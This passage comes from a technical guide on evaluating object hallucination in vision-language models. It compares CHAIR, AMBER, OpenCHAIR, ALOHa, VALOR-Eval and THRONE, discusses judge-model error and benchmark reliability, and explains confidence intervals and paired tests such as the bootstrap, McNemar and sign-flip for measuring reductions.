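5. **Apply every correction to both models and recompute the scores.** In the earlier example, 1,500 questions would give about 87 scored false yeses for the baseline and 58 for the intervention. If the audit shows that 28 in each group are correct answers, 59 and 30 remain, and the relative reduction is 49% instead of 33%.

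A small sample can reveal a serious problem. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) audited 200 items, 50 from each of its four tasks, and found that 95.3% of its labels for present objects and 99.1% for absent objects were valid. But a small sample gives only a rough correction. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen answers scored as errors turn out to be correct, the standard error of that 25% is 4.3 percentage points.

The corrected result should include the uncertainty from wrong labels. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of language-model agents, does this by simulation. It compares the original labels with a second, blind set to estimate how often each label is wrong. It then redraws all the labels at random according to those error rates and recomputes the effects, 2,000 times. One effect hardly changed, from 9.6 to 9.9. Another fell from 64.5 to 34.8, and its new interval, 22.8 to 46.9,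 didn't include the original estimate.

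## Scoring beyond a fixed object list and checking scores against people

Even flawless labels for COCO's 80 classes would leave every other object in a caption unscored. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, re-annotated 20 COCO images and scored three models' captions twice, first with CHAIR and then with a version in which a language model finds and matches the objects. The table gives the share of mentioned objects that each method counted as really there:

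| Model | CHAIR | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4V | 79.3% | 69.7% |

GPT-4V ranks first when captions are scored with CHAIR and last when they are scored with the language model. Its captions were the most detailed of the three, so they probably named more objects outside the list, where CHAIR can't detect errors. Twenty images are too few to tell which ranking is right.

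A longer object list also changes the hallucination rate. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) scored ten-word captions on COCO and on Objects365, a dataset with 365 classes that include COCO's 80. For a model built on the language model Vicuna, CHAIRi was 3.7% on COCO and 12.4% on Objects365. The paper argues that COCO scores are too optimistic because most models have trained on COCO images. That is likely, but a longer list also includes more objects that a caption can get wrong. FaithScore, a metric without an object list, uses one model to split the caption into single statements and another to check each statement against the image. The share of unsupported statements rose only from 8% on COCO to 11% on Objects365. FaithScore also covers colours, counts and relations, so the two metrics aren't strictly comparable, but its smaller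 rise suggests that unfamiliar images explain only part of the threefold rise in CHAIRi.

Matching single words also causes false alarms when a caption mentions an object without claiming that it is there. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows CHAIR counting a hallucinated person because a caption describes a fruit display as inviting for shoppers. CHAIR also matches "toilet seat" to "chair", because it lists "seat" as a synonym.

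### Five other ways to score a caption

One remedy is to annotate more objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, did this for a benchmark that needs no judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Their program extracts the nouns from a caption, keeps those on AMBER's own object list and compares them with the objects that people annotated in the image. It computes four scores:

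- CHAIR is the share of these mentions that are hallucinated.
- Hal is the share of captions with at least one hallucination.
- Cover is the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, so it is a form of object recall.
- Cog is the share of mentions that are on a list of objects a person might wrongly expect in the scene.

Qiu and colleagues object that no fixed list of objects can contain everything a detailed caption might invent. AMBER therefore still misses some invented objects, though fewer than CHAIR does.

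OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the list. Bai and colleagues explain that its images are synthetic. A text-to-image model produced them, and each comes with a caption that serves as the reference. To score a new caption, a program extracts the concrete objects, and a judge model labels each one real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026), which used 2,000 of these images, gives the score as

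$$C_O=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{hallucinated objects}+\text{real objects}}.$$

The score excludes objects that the judge labels uncertain. If a judge labels 70 objects real, 20 hallucinated and 10 uncertain, the score is 22.2%, but the true rate could be from 20% to 30%. An intervention that makes captions vaguer could lower the score by moving objects into the uncertain group. The reference can also be wrong, since an image generator sometimes omits an object in the caption it was given or adds one that isn't there.

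*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to extract the objects, but takes its references from human captions and an automatic object detector. It measures how similar in meaning each caption object is to each reference object, then uses the Hungarian matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A caption object paired with a dissimilar reference is a likely hallucination. ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT, a set of COCO captions that people had annotated for hallucinations, and 30.8% more on NoCaps, where many objects are outside COCO's classes. These figures don't account for real objects that it flagged by mistake. ALOHa can also miss a hallucination when the invented object is close in meaning to a real one, as when an invented fork might pair with a real spoon.

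Qiu and colleagues' own metric, VALOR-Eval, uses GPT-4 both to extract objects and to match them with a human list that includes the background. GPT-4 sorts the matches into direct ones and broader ones, such as "clothes" for a dress. Both kinds count towards faithfulness, but only direct matches count towards coverage:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{direct}+\text{broader matches}}{\text{objects in the caption}},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{direct matches}}{\text{annotated objects}}.$$

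Suppose an image contains a dress, a dog, a tree and a fence, and the caption mentions clothes, a dog and a bench. Faithfulness is 2/3 because the clothes and the dog are in the image. Coverage is 1/4 because "clothes" is too vague to count as mentioning the dress. Vaguer words can therefore raise a caption's faithfulness, but they lower its coverage. The two scores can differ widely. Emu2, an open model, had the highest faithfulness of ten models, at 94.2%, and the lowest coverage, at 14.1%.

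For object existence, VALOR-Eval's scores correlated with human scores at 0.91 for faithfulness and 0.89 for coverage. Qiu and colleagues measured these correlations only on InstructBLIP's output, so they didn't test whether the metric is equally accurate for a model that writes differently. They also report that VALOR-Eval found 82% to 90% of the hallucinated objects for the 20 COCO images, while CHAIR found 6% to 30%. VALOR-Eval's percentages for the three models are consistent with 8 of 9, 9 of 10 and 14 of 17 objects, so the comparison may rest on only about 36 hallucinations.

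THRONE keeps a fixed list of objects but uses a language model to interpret the caption. The tested model first describes the image in detail. A separate language model, given the description but not the image, then judges for each class on the list whether the description implies that the object is present. This is how THRONE avoids counting the shoppers. The language model can also make mistakes, and Kaul and colleagues show two versions of one model giving opposite answers to the same question about the same description. They therefore use several models and wordings of the question, and they drop a class for that image unless all the answers agree. Measured against human judgments, THRONE misjudged hallucinations at half the rate CHAIR did. The dropped cases are probably the ambiguous ones, so THRONE may look more accurate on the remaining cases than it would on all of them.

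THRONE's main score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ for each class and then averages over the classes:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

F0.5 gives precision more weight than F1 does. In the earlier example of a model that stopped naming its two hardest objects, F1 fell from 89.0% to 71.3%. F0.5 computed from the same totals would fall only to 83.8%, so it should be reported with recall, as CHAIR should.

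### How a judge model's errors affect a reduction

Let $h$ be the true share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated objects and a share $a$ of the real ones, the observed rate is

$$h_{\text{obs}}=sh+a(1-h).$$

When the same judge scores the baseline and the intervention, the observed fall in the hallucination rate is the true fall multiplied by $s-a$. If $s$ = 90% and $a$ = 5%, a true fall from 20% to 10% appears as a fall from 22.0% to 13.5%, so a relative reduction of 50% appears as 39%.

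A constant error rate therefore makes the effect look smaller, but an intervention can change the judge's error rate by changing how captions are worded. Suppose the treated model still invents 20% of the objects it mentions but now writes "what may be a bench", and the judge catches only 70% of the inventions phrased this way. The observed rate drops from 22% to 18% although the model hallucinates as much as before.

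Whether a hedged mention of a bench should count is a matter of definition that researchers need to settle before scoring. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) consider hedging desirable, so they told their annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty. Under that rule, the lower score in the example would be correct, but it would reflect more hedging rather than better recognition.

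Providers update or withdraw commercial judge models, so a baseline scored last year and an intervention scored this year may have different judges, even if both papers give the same model name. Kaul and colleagues used openly available models for this reason. Storing the captions lets researchers rescore both conditions with one judge.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats it or rewords it without changing its meaning. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is reliable but not valid.

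Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, checked hallucination benchmarks for both properties, using 20 versions of nine open models. They ran each benchmark twice with different seeds, ran it again with reworded prompts, and had people check a sample of the answers for anything inconsistent with the image. The table shows how closely the models' scores correlated with those from the original run:

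| Benchmark | Task and scoring | Repeated run | Reworded prompts | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes-or-no, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes-or-no, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | Captions, CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions, judge model | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free answers, judge's mark | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
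| GAVIE | Free answers, judge's mark | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Free answers, hallucination rate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

OpenCHAIR gave nearly the same result when repeated, but its scores agreed least with human judgments. AMBER's caption scores, which use a word list instead of a language model judge, agreed better. Replacing a word list with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee a more valid score. However, the two benchmarks use different images, and the human evaluation covered every kind of inconsistency, while both metrics count only objects.

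The low values for reworded prompts have two different causes. For the captions, Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", and some models wrote much longer or shorter captions in response. For the yes-or-no questions, they reversed the meaning, so the correct answer switched between "yes" and "no". Qwen-VL-7B answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions. To be consistent, it should have answered "yes" to 67.5% of the reversed ones, but it did so for only 2.1%, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%. This is a serious inconsistency, although it may come from poor handling of negation. The 0.36 for POPE therefore doesn't mean that its scores would change as much with an ordinary rewording.

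Yan and colleagues also checked the ground truth and judged 84% of the sampled POPE items valid. That fits the relabelling by Neuhaus and Hein, who confirmed about 85% of POPE's labels.

In the HQH benchmark, a judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any additional false claims. These narrow factual decisions are probably easier to repeat than the marks on a scale that judges give in other tests, but the group that designed HQH also designed the test on which HQH did so well.

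High correlations in the table don't show that a benchmark can measure a small reduction. The 20 model versions differed greatly in quality, so even a crude metric could put most of them in the right order. Correlation also ignores scale, so a metric that reports twice the true rate for every model correlates perfectly with the truth. For an intervention study, it would be more useful to know whether human judgments show the same change between baseline and intervention as the metric.

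The group's later benchmark, *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that question format still matters for stronger models. Several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored over 20% better on multiple-choice questions about image content than on true-or-false ones. Most models did worst on whether an object exists, one of the eight types of hallucination tested.

### The human evidence for CHAIR

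Rohrbach and colleagues compared CHAIR with human ratings in 2018. They took 500 COCO test images, each with captions from five models. Three crowd workers per image rated the captions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and their average rating for each caption was the human score. For each image, the researchers correlated the five human scores with an automatic metric's five scores, then averaged the correlations over all images. CIDEr alone reached 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIRs, which is 1 for a caption without hallucinated objects and 0 for any other, raised the correlation to 0.321. Two similar metrics, METEOR and SPICE, gained about 0.03 each.

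The gain is small partly because the added term often leaves the correlation unchanged. If none of an image's five captions contains a hallucination, all five scores rise by 1. The five models hallucinated in 7.4% to 13.6% of their captions. If their errors were independent, about 60% of the images would have no hallucinated caption, and more would if the models tended to fail on the same images. The whole gain of 0.039 must then come from the other 40% or fewer, where it would average about 0.10 or more. So people probably preferred captions without hallucinated objects, and more strongly than the overall gain suggests.

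These correlations are still weak evidence about today's captions. The workers rated how much they liked a caption, not whether its objects were real. The captions also averaged nine words, so one invented object could spoil much of the text, while a 90-word description may contain one minor error among many correct details. Feng and colleagues manually checked CHAIR's flags in LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions and rejected over half of them, which is more relevant to current use.

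### Whether yes-or-no scores predict caption scores

The same model can be right in one format and wrong in the other. For the fruit display, a model correctly answered "no" when asked about apples and oranges, but its description included both. In another of Kaul and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, then answered "yes" when asked whether there was one.

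Kaul and colleagues report that, among the models they tested, those with better yes-or-no scores often hallucinated more in their captions. The models also differ in caption length and training, which could produce this pattern even if a single change to a model usually improved or worsened both scores together. When Kaul and colleagues added a new kind of training data, caption hallucinations fell and yes-or-no results stayed the same or improved.

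They also criticise POPE for asking about only three absent objects per image. The average COCO image lacks 76.5 of the 80 classes, so POPE leaves most possible hallucinations untested. This doesn't bias the false-yes rate when the absent objects are chosen at random, but it greatly increases precision. Consider a model with a recall of 90% and a false-yes rate of 3%. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, 96.8% of its "yes" answers are correct. If it were asked about all 80 classes, only 57.9% would be correct, because most of the classes are absent.

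*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* provides a more controlled test of grounding training, which teaches models to link phrases to regions of the image. Earlier work had claimed that this training reduces hallucination, based mainly on yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls an "untested proxy" for hallucination in free text. The paper compares four base models trained with and without two kinds of grounding data, scoring them on POPE and on captions. Neither score improved consistently with grounding data.

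The published tables allow twelve comparisons between a grounded model and its base. Average POPE accuracy and CHAIRi on COCO ranked the two models the same way in six of them, which is what chance would produce. But most of the differences were tiny, and even two good metrics will give opposite rankings about half the time when an intervention has almost no effect. This result is therefore better evidence about grounding than about the metrics.

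Larger changes are more informative. On Objects365 images with questions about COCO classes, one kind of grounding data changed the scores of two models as follows:

| Base model | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, adversarial | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 83.1% → 76.1% | 65.6% → 71.7% | 14.5% → 12.7% |
| Vicuna with a different alignment module | 79.4% → 76.4% | 65.1% → 70.0% | 15.8% → 15.8% |

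In both models, accuracy fell on the easy questions and rose on the hard ones. A stronger tendency to answer "no" would produce this pattern, because it would lower recall on both sets but prevent many false yeses only on the hard questions, where the absent objects are plausible. The Llama-3 model also hallucinated less in captions, while the Vicuna model didn't change. A study that makes a claim about captions therefore has to score captions, because a lower false-yes rate isn't enough to support it.

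### Checking a judge against people

*PVFH-Bench*, the 2026 benchmark with the label audit described earlier, is a good example of how to validate a judge. Its questions are about absent objects that resemble something in the photograph, such as a magazine when the photograph shows a newspaper, and some presuppose that the object is there. Models answer in free text, and a language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, grades the answers.

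The benchmark's creators graded the models' answers to the same 200 sampled items themselves, without seeing the automatic judge's grades. They agreed with the judge on 95.5% of answers overall and 92.0% in the hardest task. They then had GPT-5.4-mini, a judge from another company, regrade every answer from all ten models. Using a second judge was a sensible precaution because a Qwen model had helped build the benchmark and Qwen models were among those tested.

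Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place under the second judge, and most overall scores changed by less than two points. But Seed-2.0-Lite's overall score fell by 4.55 points, which moved it from second place to fourth. Its score on the hardest task fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. Its answers often correctly stated that the object was absent but then gave a location anyway, either for a similar object that was really there or for the absent one. Unlike the second judge, the first tended to accept such answers.

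The human audit couldn't have revealed this reliably. It covered fifty answers per task from ten models, or about five per model, and overall agreement can be 95.5% even if the judge makes large errors on one model's style. An audit for an intervention study should therefore sample baseline and intervention answers separately and compare the judge's error rates between them. It should also report missed hallucinations and false alarms separately, because an overall agreement rate combines them.

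Human judgments vary too. Mickus and colleagues had three people mark the hallucinated words in each of 20,000 texts. The annotators agreed most on errors that human writers had invented on purpose and least on randomly chosen model output. Agreement will therefore be higher on a validation set of clear-cut examples than on a study's own captions.

Agreement also depends on what the annotators count. In one of the dataset's examples, a model describes a black sheep grazing in a field. All three annotators marked invented content, so they would agree on a per-caption score. But one marked four separate passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer as a single passage.

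## Confidence intervals for scores, differences and percentage reductions

Even with a perfect scorer and perfect labels, the hallucination rate would vary from one set of photographs to another. The baseline CHAIRs was 37.0% in the study by Sandhu and colleagues, but it might have been 35% or 39% with a different set of 400 images.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population. The score on the sample estimates the score on that population. For CHAIRs on COCO, the population is photographs like COCO's, so a narrow interval is not evidence of how often a model hallucinates objects in X-rays or screenshots.

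### The interval for a single rate

If a share $p$ of $n$ captions contains a hallucinated object, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 37% on 400 captions, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 points either way, from 32.3% to 41.7%. Sandhu and colleagues used a bootstrap instead and got almost the same range, 32.3% to 41.8%.

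The formula assumes that the sample rate is normally distributed, a poor assumption when the sample is small or the rate is near zero. A model that hallucinates in none of 400 captions gets an interval from 0% to 0%, as if its true rate were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a reply to Miller and others, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

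Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For a CHAIRs score of 37% on 400 captions, the 95% Wilson interval is 32.4% to 41.8%, practically the same as the usual formula gives. The difference is larger for low scores. For 12 hallucinated captions in 400, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, while the usual formula gives 1.3% to 4.7%. For zero in 400, the Wilson interval is 0% to 0.95%. Standard software includes the Wilson interval, so there is little reason to use anything else for CHAIRs.

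### Why CHAIRi needs a bootstrap over images

CHAIRi is the number of hallucinated mentions divided by the total number of mentions, and both numbers would be different in another sample of 400 captions. Using the total number of mentions as $n$ in the formula above treats that total as fixed. It also treats the mentions as independent, although one hallucinated object in a caption often leads to another.

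Web companies have the same problem with click-through rates. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that when an experiment assigns users to groups but measures clicks per page view, the rate is a ratio of two user-level counts and needs its own variance formula. In CHAIRi, images correspond to users, object mentions to page views and hallucinations to clicks.

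Suppose 400 captions have five object mentions each. In 300 captions every mention is correct, and each of the other 100 has two hallucinated mentions. CHAIRi is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. Treating the 2,000 mentions as independent gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, but the correct value is 0.87 because each hallucination occurs with another in the same caption.

A bootstrap over images deals with both problems:

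1. For each image, store the number of hallucinated mentions and the number of all mentions.
2. Draw 400 images at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Add up both counts over the drawn images and divide one total by the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

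Drawing mentions instead of images would break up the pairs and make the interval too narrow again.

The baseline in Sandhu and colleagues had a CHAIRi of 15.6%, with a bootstrap interval from 13.3% to 18.0%. About 900 independent mentions would give an interval of that width. The captions must have contained at least 950 mentions, because 148 captions had at least one hallucinated mention each and 148 is 15.6% of 950. The total was probably much higher, at 61 words per caption.

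Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, as it is here. The alternative is the delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its observed value. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, recommend it for large experiments. If image $j$ has $h_j$ hallucinated mentions out of $m_j$, $R$ is the pooled CHAIRi and $\bar m$ the average number of mentions, then

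$$\text{SE}(R)\approx\frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j(h_j-Rm_j)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

This gives 0.87 points for the made-up captions and is a quick check on bootstrap code.

### Six questions about one image

POPE's accuracy is a simple average, but each image has six questions. A dark or crowded photograph can make several answers wrong at once. If each image has $m$ questions and the scores on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

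$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent questions. Deng and colleagues give this factor for groups of equal size. With six questions and a within-image correlation of 0.1, it is 1.5. The 3,000 questions then carry as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the standard error is 22% larger. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and a study should estimate the correlation from its own answers.

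The false-yes rate uses only the three questions per image about absent objects. With the same correlation, the factor is therefore 1.2, and 1,500 questions give the same precision as 1,250 independent ones.

Averaging POPE's three sets narrows the confidence interval less than tripling the number of independent questions would, because the 9,000 questions concern the same 500 images and each "yes" question appears three times. If results on different questions about an image have a correlation of 0.1 and all questions are equally hard, the average is about as precise as a score from 2,500 independent questions, compared with 2,000 for a single set.

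Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require equal group sizes or a separate estimate of $\rho$. If $s_{ij}$ is the score on question $i$ about image $j$ and $\bar s$ the average over all $n$ questions, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(\sum_i(s_{ij}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within one image. If they mostly have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three text benchmarks. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per reading passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each question in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. POPE has only six questions per image, so its correction is probably closer to the lower end of this range.

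A bootstrap over images also works for POPE if each draw keeps an image's six answers together. It can handle F1 too, which isn't an average of question scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow in simulations with up to 100 items. With 500 images, this is probably a smaller problem than ignoring the grouping of answers by image, as their Bayesian alternative for F1 would.

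### Comparing two models on the same images

Some photographs are hard for every model. If the baseline and the intervention describe the same images, much of this difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. For unrelated sets of images, $r$ is zero.

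In Sandhu and colleagues' study, the standard error of CHAIRs was 2.4 points for the baseline and 2.1 for the treated model. An unpaired analysis would give the difference a standard error of 3.2 points. The published paired interval for the fall, 9.0 to 19.0 points, implies a standard error of about 2.6 and a correlation of about 0.37 between the two models' results on the same images. Without pairing, the same precision would have required almost 60% more images for each model.

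In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model alone. That rule of thumb would give 2.4 points here, close to 2.6. It is useful for papers that publish only the two rates, but Wang tested it on benchmarks that score answers as correct or incorrect, not on captions, and ignored clustering.

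For a yes-or-no outcome such as CHAIRs, all the information about the difference is in the discordant pairs, the images on which exactly one of the two models hallucinates. Let $b$ be the number on which only the baseline hallucinates (fixed captions) and $c$ the number on which only the intervention does (broken captions). Then

$$\text{fall}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

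*Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* shows how to recover such counts from two published rates and a p-value. A published interval works just as well. For Sandhu and colleagues' full method it implies roughly these numbers:

| | Treated model hallucinates | Treated model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline hallucinates** | 64 | 84 |
| **Baseline doesn't** | 28 | 224 |

The fall of 56 captions therefore combines about 84 fixed captions with 28 broken ones. Reporting only the two rates hides the 28 broken captions, which matter when an intervention is meant to be targeted. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, usefully reports how many questions each method fixed and broke.

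### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the split between fixed and broken items is more uneven than chance would produce. If the intervention has no effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to be fixed or broken, so the exact p-value is the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

Suppose the baseline hallucinates in 20 of 400 captions and the intervention in 12. If the intervention removed hallucinations from 8 captions and introduced them in none, the paired p-value is the chance that 8 tosses of a fair coin all land the same way, which is $2\times(1/2)^8$, or 0.008. If it removed them from 12 captions and introduced them in 4, the p-value is 0.077. The two rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to calculate the paired p-value.

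For larger counts there is an approximation, which compares

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more cautious version with a continuity correction, which replaces the numerator with $(|b-c|-1)^2$. Another variant, the mid-p test, is the exact test with only half the probability of the observed split counted.

For 12 fixed and 4 broken captions, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.046, the mid-p version 0.049, the exact test 0.077 and the corrected approximation 0.080. Only the first two are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so researchers should choose a version of the test before they see the results. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected approximation otherwise.

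In simulations with 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that all these versions gave false alarms at close to the intended rate of 5%. The more cautious exact and corrected versions detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the others.

McNemar's test treats every pair as independent. This is reasonable for CHAIRs, which has one caption per image, but not for POPE, which has several questions per image. An intervention that weakens the visual signal from a crowded photograph may change three of its six answers at once. The comparison depends on the within-image correlation of these changes, which can be higher or lower than that of the scores.

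Kotawala measured this correlation for pairs of language models on a 12,032-question exam, with its 14 subjects as groups. For most pairs it was almost zero. One pair had a correlation of 0.036, which, with about 859 questions per subject, made the variance more than 30 times as large. In groups of six, the same correlation would increase the variance by only 18%.

### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test works for any score and can keep grouped questions together. It assumes that if the intervention had no effect, swapping the labels "baseline" and "intervention" on an image would make no difference.

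1. Compute the difference between the two models' scores.
2. For each image, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two models' results for that image.
3. Compute the difference again with the swapped labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and count how often the new difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

The swap has to exchange both the hallucinated mentions and the total mentions for CHAIRi, and all six answers for POPE. For CHAIRs, swapping labels on a concordant image changes nothing, so with enough repetitions the test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

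If $B$ of $w$ random relabellings reach the real difference, the p-value is

$$\frac{B+1}{w+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Many programs leave it out. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this makes most published p-values from such tests too small by about $1/w$ and sometimes produces an impossible p-value of exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the relabellings all give different arrangements and none repeats the original.

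With 10,000 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is the value Sandhu and colleagues report for their full method. It means that no relabelling, or almost none, produced a fall as large as the real one, so the true p-value may be much smaller. With 84 fixed and 28 broken captions, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below one in a million.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap gives a range for the size of the effect, which neither test does. It follows the same steps as the bootstrap for CHAIRi, except that the program scores both models on each draw of images and stores the difference between their scores. The middle 95% of the stored differences is the confidence interval. Drawing images separately for each model would destroy the pairing and usually make the interval wider.

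The method has a weakness when there are few discordant pairs. If 8 captions were fixed and none broken, no resample can contain a broken one, so the interval can't extend below zero, even if there is little evidence that the intervention never breaks a caption. The problem can arise in a large set of images if few pairs are discordant.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. In Sandhu and colleagues' results for the controller without the adapter, CHAIRs was 37.0% for the baseline (interval 32.3% to 41.8%) and 31.0% with the controller (26.5% to 35.8%). These intervals overlap by 3.5 points, but the paired interval for the 6.0-point fall runs from 0.8 to 11.3 points, which excludes zero, and the sign-flip test gave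 a p-value of 0.029.

With these standard errors, the two separate intervals stop overlapping only if the fall exceeds about 9.3 points. An unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero once the fall exceeds about 6.6 points, and the paired interval does so above about 5.3. Requiring the separate intervals not to overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both estimates were likely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions. Overlap is therefore inconclusive, although a lack of overlap does indicate a difference.

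This result for the controller is still weak. Sandhu and colleagues tested three treatments on two scores, and a false alarm is more likely in six tests than in one. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* and *A, B, C, or Stable?* use, corrects for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The controller's p-value of 0.029 is the fifth smallest of the six, so it becomes 0.057. The full method's p-value stays far below 0.05.

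### From a difference to a percentage reduction

A relative reduction is 1 minus the ratio of the two rates. Its uncertainty comes from both rates, including the baseline in the denominator. Because a ratio can't be negative and its distribution is lopsided for small counts, statisticians usually compute the interval on a logarithmic scale and then convert it back. If $x$ of $n$ captions contain a hallucination before the intervention and $y$ after it, the interval for the ratio is

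$$\frac{y}{x}\,e^{\pm1.96\,\text{SE}_{\log}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\log}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac1x+\dfrac1y-\dfrac2n}&\text{unpaired}\\[2ex]\sqrt{\dfrac{b+c}{xy}}&\text{paired.}\end{cases}$$

A fall from 20 to 12 hallucinated captions in 400 is a fall from 5% to 3%, or a 40% reduction. The unpaired standard error is 0.358 and the ratio is 0.6, so the interval for the ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.21. The data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction to a 21% increase. The paired intervals depend on the discordant pairs:

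| Analysis | Fixed / broken | p-value | Fall in points (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Unknown | 0.15 | −0.7 to 4.7 | −21% to 70% |
| Paired | 8 / 0 | 0.008 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 14% to 58% |
| Paired | 12 / 4 | 0.077 | 0.05 to 3.95 | 0.5% to 64% |

In the last row, both intervals barely exclude zero, although the exact p-value is above 0.05. The intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for 16 discordant pairs. The result should be considered borderline whichever number the paper emphasised. Even in the best case, with 8 fixed and none broken, the reduction could plausibly be as small as 14%, so "reduces hallucination by 40%" is more precise than the data allow.

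Deng and colleagues also use the delta method for percentage changes, which gives an interval symmetric around the estimate. In their simulations with rates of 50% and 60%, it performed well with 200 or more observations per group. The choice of method matters more with counts as low as 20 and 12. For these counts, the unpaired delta interval runs from a 2% increase to an 82% reduction, while the logarithmic interval runs from a 21% increase to a 70% reduction.

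For Sandhu and colleagues' fall from 148 to 92 captions, the reconstructed counts give a relative reduction of 37.8%, with an interval from about 26% to 48%. Dividing the ends of the interval for the absolute fall (9.0 and 19.0 percentage points) by the baseline rate gives 24% to 51%. This shortcut ignores the uncertainty of the baseline, and the range is too wide here because samples of images with an unusually high baseline rate also tend to show a larger fall.

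A paired bootstrap doesn't need a separate formula, because the program computes the relative reduction in each resample and takes the percentiles. This also works for CHAIRi and the false-yes rate, as long as the baseline has enough errors that no resample is likely to have a baseline rate near zero.

### Low and high baselines

The baseline also affects how precise a percentage is. All three rows below assume 400 captions per model and an unpaired analysis:

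| Change in CHAIRs | Fall in points (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
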